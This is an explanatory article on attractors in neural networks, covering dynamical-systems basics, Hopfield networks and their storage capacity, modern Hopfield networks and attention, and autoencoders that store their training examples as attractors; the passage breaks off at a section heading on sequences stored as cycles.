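# Attractors in the latent spaces of neural networks and their use in interpretability

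## What an attractor is and which repeated steps in a network can have one

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from nearby as it repeats the same step. For example, a pendulum with friction ends up hanging straight down however it starts to swing. The concept comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a state changes under a fixed rule. Some researchers use it to explain how an artificial neural network holds a memory, or why small disturbances to its input leave its output unchanged. Others work in interpretability, which studies what a trained network has learned and how it produces its outputs. They look for what the network has learned in the internal states it settles into.

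Between input and output, a network computes lists of numbers called activations. A list of k numbers is a vector, or a point in a k-dimensional space. The network's latent space is the space of these internal activation vectors, and each input corresponds to a point in it. Movement in this space requires a step, which is a function f that maps each point to a point in the same space. Repeating the step from a starting point z(0) gives a sequence, z(t+1) = f(z(t)). An attractor belongs to a particular f, so the claim that a network "has an attractor" is incomplete unless the step is specified.

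### Fixed points, basins and cycles

A fixed point is a state z that the step leaves unchanged, so that f(z) = z. It is an attractor if nearby states converge to it when the step is repeated. A pendulum balanced exactly upright is at a fixed point that is not an attractor, because the slightest push sends it away. The starting states that converge to an attractor form its basin of attraction.

A network with a single unit that feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 2 can show all of this. It computes f(z) = tanh(2z), where tanh is an S-shaped function, common in neural networks, that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. It has three fixed points: 0, about 0.9575 and about −0.9575. Applying f repeatedly to 0.1 gives 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954 and 0.957, after which the value hardly changes. Starting at −0.1 gives the same numbers with a minus sign. Every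 positive start ends at 0.9575 and every negative start at −0.9575, so each of these points is an attractor with half the number line as its basin, and 0 is the border between the basins. The end state depends only on the sign of the starting number, so the unit can store one bit. This memory tolerates noise, because a change in the starting number from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, doesn't affect the end state.

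The slope of f at a fixed point determines whether nearby states move toward it or away from it. The course notes *Maps and their bifurcation* derive this rule by starting with a state z that differs from the fixed point by a small amount y. One step multiplies y by approximately the slope, so n steps multiply it by approximately the slope to the power n. The difference therefore shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grows if the slope is outside that range. At 0 the slope of tanh(2z) is 2, which is why the first step from 0.1 almost doubles it. At 0.9575 the slope is about 0.166, and the remaining distance shrinks by about that factor at each of the last steps of the path above, from 0.021 to 0.0036 to 0.0006. If the slope is exactly 1 or −1, it isn't enough to determine whether nearby states approach the fixed point.

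Repetition can also settle into a cycle, a set of states that the system visits in turn. If the sign of the example is flipped, so that the step is −tanh(2z), the path from 0.1 goes to −0.197, 0.376, −0.636, 0.854 and −0.936, then settles into alternating between about 0.9575 and −0.9575. These two numbers are no longer fixed points of the step, but each is a fixed point of the step applied twice. The test for a cycle therefore multiplies the slopes at all its points. Here the product is 0.166 times 0.166, or about 0.028, which is well below 1, so the cycle attracts.

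### The Jacobian test and contraction

In a space of many dimensions, a displacement can shrink in one direction and grow in another, so the Jacobian replaces the single slope. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and it turns a small displacement before the step into the approximate displacement after it. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a rotation combined with a rescaling, and their absolute value gives the rescaling in the long run. The spectral radius of a matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue. If the Jacobian at a fixed point has a spectral radius below 1, the fixed point is an attractor. If any eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, some nearby states move away.

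Many fixed points of real networks are saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) trained a network of 1,000 units to hold three independent bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. The trained network had eight attractors, one for each combination of the bits, which nobody had designed into it. Between them lay saddles with a single unstable direction. Stronger pulses to one bit carried the state closer to a saddle, and strong enough pulses carried it past the saddle to settle at the attractor on the other side. The saddle plays the same role here as 0 does in the one-unit example.

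The spectral radius determines whether displacements shrink in the long run, but it does not limit how much they can grow in the first few steps. For example, the matrix [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]] sends a displacement (x, y) to (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every displacement eventually shrinks toward zero when the matrix is applied repeatedly. But the displacement (0, 1) first becomes (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), (7.5, 0.125) and (5, 0.0625), and it is not shorter than it was at the start until the eighth step. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector in one step is its spectral norm, which is slightly above 10 for this matrix.

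*Associating the Invariant Subspaces of a Non-Normal Matrix with Transient Effects* (Reuter, 2019) describes when the two measures lead to different conclusions. If a matrix is normal, meaning it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other, eigenvalues below 1 guarantee steady decay. Temporary growth is possible when the matrix is not normal, and it does occur when the angle between two eigenvectors is small enough. The example is an extreme case, in which the two eigenvectors have merged into one.

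This matters for a network because the Jacobian is accurate only for small displacements. A disturbance that grows tenfold before it decays may leave the region where the approximation holds and end in a different basin, so a fixed point that passes the eigenvalue test can still be fragile in practice.

Contraction is a stronger property. A map is a contraction if, for some fixed C below 1, it reduces the distance between any two points to at most C times its original value. A differentiable map on the whole latent space meets this condition exactly when the spectral norm of its Jacobian is at most C at every point, not just at the fixed point. Banach's fixed-point theorem, from 1922, states that a contraction from a complete space to itself has exactly one fixed point, and that repeated application converges to it from every starting point. The whole of a k-dimensional latent space is complete,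 so the theorem applies there.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) write in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* that a unique solution exists "if and only if" the map is a contraction, but the matrix above is a counterexample. It has one fixed point, the origin, and every starting point converges there, even though the first step can move two points ten times further apart.

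Whether a map is a contraction also depends on how distance is measured. If x is measured in units a hundred times larger, the same matrix becomes [[0.5, 0.1], [0, 0.5]], with a spectral norm of about 0.55 and unchanged eigenvalues. The scale of a coordinate in a latent space is often an arbitrary result of training, which is a reason to trust claims about the spectral radius at a fixed point more than claims about contraction in general.

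A contraction can store only one memory, because it has at most one fixed point. If it had two, the step would leave both where they are and so fail to reduce the distance between them. A network whose step contracted everywhere would therefore end in the same state whatever it started from. Storing several memories requires contraction that is only local. In the one-unit example, the slope is below 1 wherever z is further than about 0.44 from zero. From 0.5 upwards the slope never exceeds 0.84, and the step maps that half-line into itself, so Banach's theorem applies there, and likewise from −0.5 downwards. Within about 0.44 of zero, the step stretches distances, and without that stretching there would be no border between the two memories. A basin can be much larger than the region of contraction around its attractor. For example, 0.1 lies where the step stretches distances, but a network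 started there still ends at 0.9575.

### Lines, slow points and larger sets

A line attractor can hold a continuous quantity, such as a running total, which a handful of separate points cannot. It is a line of fixed or slow points that attracts states from the sides and lets them rest anywhere along it. For example, take the step that sends (x, y) to (x, 0.5y). Repeating the step shrinks y toward 0 and leaves x unchanged, and every point with y = 0 is fixed. The Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 0.5 across the line and an eigenvalue of 1 along it. No single point on the line is an attractor, because its neighbours on the line never move closer to it.

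Training by small numerical adjustments will rarely produce an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Suppose that the step sends x to 0.999x instead. The line of fixed points then shrinks to the origin, and every other state drifts towards it. But x takes about 690 steps to halve, and over a sequence of fifty steps it loses less than 5 per cent. A state that the step changes very little is called a slow point, and one can treat it as an approximate fixed point. Sussillo and Barak justify this treatment on the grounds that the remaining motion is negligible over the time in which the network does its work. The same state may therefore count as fixed for a short task and as moving for a long one, so a report of slow points needs to include a time scale. Researchers find slow points, like fixed points, by numerical search.

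On some attractors, the state never comes to rest or repeats. On a chaotic attractor, the state stays within a bounded region, but nearby states separate exponentially until they are as far apart as the region allows.

Because these sets vary so much, mathematicians have not agreed on one definition. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define an attracting set by three conditions: the step maps the set onto itself, states that start close enough stay close, and all states in some neighbourhood converge to it. The second condition is needed because states that start near a set can move far away before converging to it. For example, a state might move forward around a circle at each step, fast on the far side and ever more slowly near a point P, where it stops. Every start converges to P, but a start just past P has to travel the whole way round to get there.

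In 1985, Milnor proposed a definition that admits P. Under this definition, the starting states that converge to the set must have positive measure, so that a start chosen at random has some chance of ending there, and no smaller closed set can attract essentially the same starting states. Researchers establish something close to this when they run a few thousand random starts and record where they stop. To show that a small push away from the end state would die out, they also need the Jacobian or a direct test with small pushes.

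*Attraction and Repulsion* explains in a footnote that the word "attractor" "simply describes where typical orbits actually go". The footnote responds to evolutionary biologists who objected to the word because it seemed to them to imply a purpose or a hidden force. In a network, too, the repeated step alone produces the long-run result, and the attractor is a description of that result.

### Five kinds of repetition

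Researchers describe attractors for at least five different repeated steps. These steps differ in whether they apply the same map each time and whether the model repeats them in normal use, and these two differences determine how much an attractor can explain.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries its latent state along, using the same weights at every time step. This is the original setting, and the repetition is part of how the model works. The complication is the input. The next state depends on the current state and on the current input, so the map is the same from step to step only while the input stays the same. Sussillo and Barak met this in a network that they trained to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input to select the frequency. Each fixed point that they found belonged to one value of the input and did not exist at the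 others. An attractor of a recurrent network is thus an attractor under a stated input, often silence. (Their networks also run in continuous time. The function that they study gives the velocity of the state and not the next state, so a fixed point is where it equals zero, and the stability test asks for eigenvalues with negative real parts.)

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses an input into a latent vector, and a decoder D, which reconstructs the input from that vector. Decoding a latent vector and encoding the result gives another latent vector, so E(D(z)) can serve as a repeated step. Fumero and colleagues study this step, which needs no additional training. It is mathematically the cleanest of the five cases because the map is the same every time and no outside input disturbs it. In normal use, however, an autoencoder encodes once and decodes once, and it is researchers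 who add the repetition. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct well means that the step barely moves the latent vectors of familiar inputs, but that alone does not force nearby vectors to converge on them.

In every normal run, a looped model applies the same block of layers, with the same weights, several times to its own latent state before it produces an output. If the block also receives the prompt on each pass, each prompt gives a separate map with its own fixed points. The number of passes is finite and may be small, so the model may produce its output before the state gets close to an attractor. In the one-unit example, three steps from 0.1 lead to 0.636, with a third of the way to the attractor still to go.

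Most language models are transformers without loops. Each layer adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream, and passes it on to the next layer. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) point out in *Chaos in reason* that every layer has its own weights, so the layers do not repeat a single step. Layer 11 may move a state a long way even if layer 10 leaves it unchanged, so there is no single f for the equation f(z) = z. It is therefore misleading to treat depth as time and say that the vector "settles" as it moves through the layers. Researchers can still measure whether a small change to the vector at one layer grows or shrinks by the time it reaches the output. This measures stability over a fixed number of steps, and calling the result an attractor uses the word loosely.

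Finally, the repeated step can act on whole texts. A user or program can ask a language model to rewrite a passage, then give it the result with the same request, and so on. The map is the same each time if the instruction does not change and the model always picks its most probable continuation. If the model samples its words at random, as most deployed models do, the same text can lead to different successors, and one can only describe where texts tend to go. The state is a text rather than a point in the latent space. The user or program has to repeat the rewriting request, because the model on its own answers only once.

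In ordinary generation, the model itself repeats a smaller step, adding one token (a word or a piece of one) to the text so far each time. Jaca and colleagues follow the latent vector of the newest token through this process and report that nearby trajectories diverge in sudden jumps while remaining bounded, which they interpret as a sign of chaos. This vector is only part of the state, however, since the next token depends on the whole context.

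Texts also differ from latent vectors in that there are only finitely many below a given length. A deterministic rewriting rule that stays below that length must eventually repeat a text, and from then on it cycles. Finding a cycle is therefore not informative by itself, but a short cycle that many different texts reach within a few rounds would be.

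## How Hopfield networks store memories as attractors

The designer of a Hopfield network chooses its attractors in advance, so researchers can compare what the network should store with the states it actually settles into. In most other networks, researchers have to search for attractors after training and then work out what they correspond to. John Hopfield described the model in 1982 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics partly for this work.

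*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that retrieves a whole item from any sufficient part of it. In Hopfield's example, the memory should retrieve the full reference to a 1941 physics article by Kramers and Wannier from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally even from the misspelled "Vannier, (1941)". If the full reference is an attractor and the fragment is a starting state in its basin, repeating the network's update step fills in the rest.

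### Weights, updates and energy

The network has N units, and each unit i has a state sᵢ of +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0. The ±1 version, which Dehghani (2026) uses in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, is easier to analyse.) Each pair of units has a weight wᵢⱼ that is the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. The input to unit i is hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ, the sum of the other units' states, each multiplied by its weight. To update the unit, the network sets sᵢ to the sign of hᵢ, or leaves it unchanged if hᵢ is zero. It updates one unit at a time, so every update uses the latest states of the others. The repeated step f is one pass through all the units in a fixed order, and a state is a fixed point if no unit changes during a pass.

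The weights come directly from the patterns to be stored. Each pattern ξ, a list of N values of ±1, adds ξᵢξⱼ/N to the weight between units i and j. This is the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that joint activity strengthens the connection between two cells. The weight between two units is positive if they have the same value in most patterns and negative if they usually differ.

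To prove that the network settles, Hopfield assigned each state an energy, E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j. The energy is low when units with a positive weight between them have the same state and units with a negative weight between them have opposite states. Changing unit i from sᵢ to sᵢ′ changes the energy by −(sᵢ′ − sᵢ)hᵢ, where hᵢ is the unit's input. This step requires symmetric weights, because sᵢ appears once with wᵢⱼ and once with wⱼᵢ, and the two terms combine into one only if these weights are equal. A unit flips only when its state and its input have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. Because the network has finitely many states, the energy can't keep falling, and the flips must stop. They stop at a state whose energy no single flip can lower, which may or may not be a stored pattern.

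### A network of four units

Suppose a network of four units stores the single pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). The weights are ξᵢξⱼ/4, which is 1/4 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and −1/4 for the other four pairs. Flipping the first unit gives (−1, 1, −1, −1). The input to unit 1 is then 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, so updating it returns it to 1. This update lowers the energy from 0, with three pairs contributing −1/4 and three contributing +1/4, to −1.5, with all six contributing −1/4. The inputs to the other three units match their current signs, so the network recovers the stored pattern whichever unit it updates first.

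The mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1) is also a fixed point. Reversing every unit leaves all the products sᵢsⱼ unchanged, so its energy is also −1.5. It is the simplest example of a spurious attractor, one that was not deliberately stored. Of the other fourteen possible states, four differ from the stored pattern in one unit and return to it, and four differ from the mirror image in one unit and return to that. The remaining six, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), have an energy of 0.5 and can end at either attractor, depending on which unit the network updates first.

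If all four units updated at once, a network starting at (1, 1, 1, 1) would alternate forever between that state and (−1, −1, −1, −1). The proof therefore applies only when units update one at a time.

Symmetric weights guarantee that a Hopfield network settles into a stable state, but networks without them can settle too. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units with random asymmetric weights and found that most runs still ended at a stable state. A few entered a short cycle or wandered chaotically within a small region of state space. Designing an energy function is a convenient way to guarantee attractors, but autoencoders can memorise training examples as attractors without one.

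### Interference and spurious attractors

When a network stores several patterns, each weight is a sum of contributions from all of them, so the patterns interfere with each other. Suppose a network of N units stores p random patterns and is exactly in one of them. That pattern contributes a term of size 1 to each unit's input, which holds the unit in place. The other patterns add noise with mean zero and variance of about p/N. A unit flips wrongly when the noise is larger than this term and has the opposite sign. With 100 patterns in 1,000 units, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.32, and roughly one unit in 1,300 flips.

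Similar patterns interfere with each other more than dissimilar ones. In simulations with 100 units, Hopfield stored seven random patterns and an eighth that he made by changing some units of one of the seven. When this pattern and the original differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. With 20, their attractors were usually distinct but had moved away from the stored patterns, and with 10 the attractors had often merged.

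Interference also creates attractors that match no stored pattern. The overlap between a state and a pattern is the average of sᵢξᵢ over all units, so it is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the mirror image and about 0 for an unrelated state. With Hebbian weights, the energy equals −N/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps with all stored patterns, apart from a constant. Because the overlaps are squared, a pattern and its mirror image have the same energy. A state that overlaps moderately with several patterns can also have low energy, because their contributions add.

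For example, three random patterns have a majority state, in which each unit takes the value that at least two of them share. This state differs from each pattern only where the other two both disagree with it, which happens for a quarter of the units, so its overlap with each pattern is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The input to each unit is then approximately half the sum of the three patterns' values at that unit. This sum has the same sign as the majority value, so no unit flips. Dehghani gives the energy of such a mixture as about −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a stored pattern. The mixture therefore has a higher energy than its three components, but no single flip lowers its energy.

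Spurious stable states, which match no stored pattern, take up a noticeable share of the state space. Hopfield stored five patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85 per cent of the runs ended at a stored pattern or its mirror image, 5 per cent ended very near one, and 10 per cent ended at stable states "of no obvious meaning". The basins of the ten intended attractors (the five patterns and their mirror images) were also very uneven, and runs were up to twenty times as likely to end at some as at others. How often random starts reach an attractor therefore doesn't reliably show whether it was intended.

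### Where the figure of 0.138 comes from

Hopfield found by simulation that a network of N units can store about 0.15N patterns before errors in recall become severe. When he stored 15 patterns in a network of 100 units, about half of them led to stable states with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest led to states quite unlike the stored pattern.

The more precise figure of 0.138N comes from later work by the physicists Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky. The simple noise estimate is too optimistic because a wrong unit changes the input to all the others and can cause further errors. The physicists' equations, as Dehghani presents them, include this feedback and give a stable state close to a stored pattern up to about 0.138 patterns per unit. At that limit, about 1.6 per cent of the state's units are wrong, compared with 0.35 per cent in the simple estimate. Beyond the limit, this state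 disappears, so recall fails suddenly. The network still has many attractors, but they no longer correspond to the stored patterns.

The figure assumes that the patterns are random and independent, with +1 and −1 equally likely, that the weights follow the Hebbian rule, that the updates involve no randomness, and that the number of units tends to infinity. Other learning rules can store up to N patterns by some criteria. The figure also allows a few wrong units. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) cites a proven limit of N/(2 ln N) if a given pattern has to be stable in every unit, and half of that if all patterns have to be. For 1,000 units, these limits are about 72 and 36 patterns, compared with 138.

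### Dense associative memories

In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) traced the low capacity to the energy function, which squares the sum of products sᵢξᵢ between the state and each stored pattern. In a network of 100 units, this sum is 100 for a pattern that the state matches exactly and typically about 10 in absolute value for an unrelated one. Squaring gives 10,000 and 100, so a hundred unrelated patterns contribute as much as the matching one. Cubing gives 1,000,000 and 1,000, so it would take a thousand unrelated patterns to do the same.

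A dense associative memory has the energy E = −Σ F(ξ·s), where the sum runs over the stored patterns, ξ·s is the sum of the products of a pattern's values and the units' states, and F can be any suitable function, such as xⁿ. In an update, a unit is set to whichever of its two states gives the lower energy with all other units held fixed. If n is 2, this is the Hopfield network. For larger n, the capacity grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹, where N is the number of units. With 1,000 units, the formula for error-free recall gives about 24,000 patterns for n = 3, compared with 72 for n = 2. An odd n also stops the patterns' mirror images from being attractors, because an odd power of a negative number is negative, which gives the mirror image a high energy.

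The choice of n also affects what a stored pattern looks like. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks that learned their stored patterns while learning to classify handwritten digits. With n = 2 or 3, individual patterns did not look like digits, and many of them contributed to each classification. With n = 20 or 30, many patterns resembled whole digits, and Krotov and Hopfield call these prototypes. So even in a network with an explicit energy, a person may be unable to recognise what a single stored pattern represents.

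Demircigil and colleagues replaced the power with an exponential, F(x) = eˣ, and proved that the number of random patterns can then grow exponentially with N, up to about 2^(N/2), or e^(0.35N). Storing more patterns makes the basins smaller, and close to this maximum the patterns are fixed points but the network can correct almost no errors. For the network to correct patterns with 10 per cent of their units wrong, the bound falls to about e^(0.18N), which is still exponential in N.

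### Continuous states and the match with attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, adapted the exponential model to states with continuous values. Let x₁, …, x_K be the stored vectors, z the state and β a positive number that sets how sharply the network separates the patterns. Apart from a constant, the energy is

E(z) = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(β xₖ·z) + ½ z·z.

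The first term is low when z points in the direction of a stored vector, and the second keeps z from growing without limit. The update rule is

f(z) = Σ pₖxₖ, with p = softmax(βx₁·z, …, βx_K·z).

The softmax function takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Each update therefore replaces the state with a weighted average of the stored vectors, giving the most weight to those most similar to the state. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeating the update never raises the energy and that the energy converges to its value at a fixed point.

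An example with two stored vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows the effect of β. If u is the difference between the two coordinates of the state, one update turns u into tanh(βu/2). With β = 4 this is tanh(2u), the one-unit network of the previous section. Its attractors at u = ±0.9575 correspond to the states (0.979, 0.021) and (0.021, 0.979), each close but not equal to a stored vector. With β = 1, the slope of tanh(βu/2) at u = 0 is only 0.5, and every starting state converges to (0.5, 0.5), the average of the stored vectors, so the network retrieves neither. The network has a separate attractor for each stored vector only when β is greater than 2.

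Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point:

- If no stored vector is well separated from the others, there is one global fixed point near the average of all of them.
- If some vectors are similar to each other and far from the rest, there is a fixed point near the average of that subset, which they call a metastable state.
- If a vector is well separated from all others, there is a fixed point close to that single vector.

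In an example of the second kind, a network with β = 4 stores (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) and (−1, 0) and starts exactly at the first vector. The second coordinate falls from 0.2 to 0.032 and then to 0.005 in the first two updates. The state moves away from the stored vector and settles near (1, 0), midway between the two similar vectors. This is the continuous counterpart of the mixtures and merged memories in the binary model.

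Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of random vectors of equal length that each have their own fixed point and basin can grow exponentially with the dimension d. In their examples, the guaranteed minimum is only 7 vectors for d = 20 and about 11 for d = 75, though the true capacity may be much larger. Dehghani cautions against comparing such capacities across models, because they use different criteria for success. One criterion may require every unit of a binary pattern to be correct, while another requires only a fixed point near a continuous pattern.

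The update rule has the same form as attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the token's vector by three learned matrices. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every key, divides by the square root of the dimension of the keys, applies softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average the values. These weights equal those of a Hopfield update if the keys are the stored vectors, the query is the state and β is one over that square root. The outputs are also equal if the values equal the keys. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) therefore limits the exact match to a single attention head with identity matrices in place of the learned ones.

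### What the match implies for trained transformers

Ramsauer and colleagues used the match between attention and the Hopfield update rule to classify the attention heads of BERT, a language model from 2018. For each head, they counted how many of the largest softmax weights were needed to reach a total of 0.90. If the count was more than half the number of tokens, they classified the head as averaging over nearly everything. If it was at most 1/32 of the tokens, they classified the head as retrieving a single pattern or a small metastable state, which is an average over a few patterns. Very broad averaging was common in the lower layers, and medium-sized averages were most common in the last ones. They concluded that the heads are mostly "in metastable states".

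However, the measurement describes the weights after one attention operation, which do not determine the fixed point. In the two-vector example with β = 4, a state with u = 0.1 gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40, which the count classifies as an average over both vectors. But repeating the update leads to weights of 0.979 and 0.021, a fixed point near one of the vectors. BERT performs the operation once per layer, so the classification shows how widely each head spreads its attention, but not whether the head has attractors.

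Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is enough to come very close to the fixed point if the stored vectors are well separated. Whether the keys in a trained model meet this condition has to be tested, and attention heads that spread their weights over many tokens seem less likely to meet it.

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) tested the match between attention and Hopfield networks on small models trained for the purpose. Each input contained 500 clean vectors and one noisy vector, all with 16 dimensions, and the model had to estimate the original of the noisy one. The clean vectors came from a random subspace, a sphere or a set of clusters, depending on the task. The trained attention layers came close to the best possible error, and their learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, as an exact match requires.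 In the softmax models, the layer's computation equals one step of descent on a Hopfield-type energy, with the clean vectors as the stored patterns.

This is good evidence that training can produce the Hopfield update, but it is also evidence against interpreting attention as memory retrieval. The best estimate of a noisy vector is usually a weighted average of several possibilities, which one step of the update provides. In a two-dimensional example with heavy noise, Smart and colleagues found that repeating the step could make the estimate worse. The estimate could end at an attractor, a distant minimum of the energy that no longer depended on the noisy vector, and so lose the information the model needed.

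*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) matches attention to a more general Hopfield network in the limit where the network's hidden units adjust instantly. The paper modifies attention by carrying the state of these units from layer to layer, which reportedly improved results on several language and image tasks. The improvement supports using the theory to design models, but because it came from a modified transformer, it is not evidence of attractors in a standard one.

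In a full transformer, the conditions for the match also fail from one layer to the next. Because attention applies a learned value matrix, its output generally isn't a new query for the same keys. The layer adds this output to the residual stream, whereas a Hopfield update replaces the state. A feedforward block then changes the vector further. The next layer also has different stored patterns, because it has its own weights and the other tokens' vectors have changed. Each layer would therefore have its own energy, and a step that lowers one layer's energy may raise the next layer's. Smart and colleagues leave open whether several layers could together carry out repeated steps on a common energy. Without such a result, evidence for attractors in ordinary language models has to come from measurements of their activations.

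## Autoencoders that memorise their training examples

Some autoencoders end up with an attractor at every training example, so anyone who repeatedly feeds the network's output back in as input can recover the training data. In a Hopfield network, the Hebbian rule places the attractors at the stored patterns. An autoencoder is instead trained by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights in many small steps until its output matches its input on the training examples, and this objective does not require attractors.

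An autoencoder f(x) = D(E(x)) encodes an input and decodes the result. Its training loss for examples x₁, …, xₙ is the sum of ‖f(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖². Many autoencoders compress the input in a narrow middle layer, but those in this section have enough weights to fit every training example almost exactly. The repeated step here is f, which maps images to images, rather than the latent step E(D(z)). If f leaves x unchanged, then E(D(z)) leaves the latent vector E(x) unchanged, and the Jacobians of the two steps have the same non-zero eigenvalues at these points.

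### Why a fitted example need not be an attractor

When the loss is close to zero, each training example is nearly a fixed point, but the loss does not constrain the Jacobian there. The identity function f(x) = x has zero loss on any data, but all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are 1, and it returns a damaged image unchanged.

In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2019, first released in 2018), Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues analyse a single linear layer whose weights start at zero. Gradient descent turns the layer into a projection onto the span of the training examples, the set of all images made by scaling and adding them. Every image in the span is a fixed point, and applying the layer once removes any part of an input that lies outside the span. After training on a single photograph, for example, the layer would also leave a half-brightness copy unchanged. The result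 resembles a line attractor, and no individual training example attracts its neighbours.

With a nonlinear layer, the outcome depends on the weights. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, analyse a network with one hidden layer and a single training example x of length 1. They choose starting weights that keep every output a multiple of x. After training, the network maps s times x to φ(vs)/φ(v) times x, where φ is the hidden units' nonlinear function and v is a learned weight. When s = 1, the output is x for any v. The slope of φ(vs)/φ(v) at s = 1 is vφ′(v)/φ(v), which is the Jacobian's only non-zero eigenvalue at x.

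In their example, φ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training moves v from 1 to about 0.929, which gives an eigenvalue of 0.263, so x is an attractor. But v = −2, with the output weights adjusted to match, fits x equally well and gives an eigenvalue of −1.76. An input of 1.01x would then become about 0.983x, which is further from x and on the other side of it. Whether x is an attractor therefore depends on which of the many perfectly fitting solutions gradient descent reaches. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler prove that gradient descent can reach a solution that makes a single training example an attractor, but rely on experiments for several examples.

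### Networks that store hundreds of images

The 2019 paper reports the first such experiments on deep networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 10 layers of 512 units on 100 points from a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. When they applied the autoencoder repeatedly to its own output, from 1,000 evenly spaced starting points, most of the paths ended at training points. A network with 14 layers, trained on 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, turned arbitrary images into one of the 20 after a single application.

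Paths that end at training examples suggest that those examples are attractors, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this directly in their 2020 paper. They trained a network with 10 layers of 1,024 units on 500 photographs from ImageNet-64, a collection of images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, until the mean squared error fell below 10⁻⁸. They then computed the Jacobian at each photograph and found that every eigenvalue was below 1 in absolute value, so all 500 were attractors. Networks of the same depth with 2,048 units per layer stored 2,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 black-and-white images from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs.

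The very low error matters because the eigenvalue test applies at a fixed point, and the training images are only approximate fixed points of a trained network. Suppose the step moves a training image by a distance r and reduces distances around it to at most C times their original value. A true fixed point then lies within r/(1 − C) of the image, provided the contraction holds that far out. This bound is 10r when C = 0.9 and 1000r when C = 0.999, so weak contraction requires a much closer fit.

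Many of the paper's other networks fitted examples without storing them as attractors. With 100 MNIST digits and layers of 512 units, the number of attractors rose from 0 with one hidden layer to 12 at a depth of 6, 49 at 16 and 99 at 31. In runs on 100 CIFAR10 images, the number ranged from 6 to 100 depending on the choice of nonlinear function and starting weights, although every counted run had reached the same low error. The paper states that attractors arise in all settings where training succeeded, but this is correct only in the sense that each setting produced some.

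Radhakrishnan and colleagues find even this surprising. They reason that each of the d eigenvalues, where d is the number of pixel values, might be below 1 about half the time, which would give a fixed point a 1/2ᵈ chance of being an attractor. This estimate wrongly treats the eigenvalues as independent. In the linear case above, all the eigenvalues for directions outside the span are zero, because a network trained from zero weights never learns to preserve those directions. This leaves unexplained why the other eigenvalues, one for each direction in which the training examples differ, also fall below 1.

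### Recovery from damaged images and the search for spurious attractors

The ImageNet-64 network recovered many training photographs from damaged copies. Radhakrishnan and colleagues covered parts of the images with coloured squares or random noise, then applied the network repeatedly until the output converged. Even with half of an image damaged, the recovery rate was well above chance. Some damaged images lay in the wrong basin and converged to a different training photograph, often one with similar content. The recovery rates were close to those of a simple search for the training image closest to the damaged one, pixel by pixel.

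To look for spurious attractors, they started the same network from 40,000 ImageNet-64 test images and 20,000 images of random noise. Every run that they report ended at one of the 500 training photographs. If the test images are a random sample of similar photographs, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 13,000 such photographs would lead to a spurious attractor. These runs don't rule out attractors with tiny basins or basins far from both photographs and noise.

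Other networks did have spurious attractors. The paper shows examples from several networks with 11 hidden layers of 256 units, trained on 100 CIFAR10 images. Later researchers sometimes overlook these attractors. Jiang and Pehlevan, for instance, describe the autoencoders as reportedly free of them, which is true of the ImageNet-64 network and a small two-dimensional example but not of the method in general.

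Low error on new images is not evidence against memorisation, because an autoencoder can reconstruct them accurately in a single pass and still have its training examples as attractors. On 58,000 digits that it had not seen in training, the MNIST network's mean squared error after one step was only 0.0135, so it seemed to have learned to copy digits in general. Repeating the step turned these digits into training examples. The 2019 paper proves that for any training set and any error bound above zero, some two-layer network has all the examples as attractors and an average reconstruction error below that bound. For example, a function can equal the identity almost everywhere but be slightly flatter in a small region around each example.

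### Sequences stored as cycles

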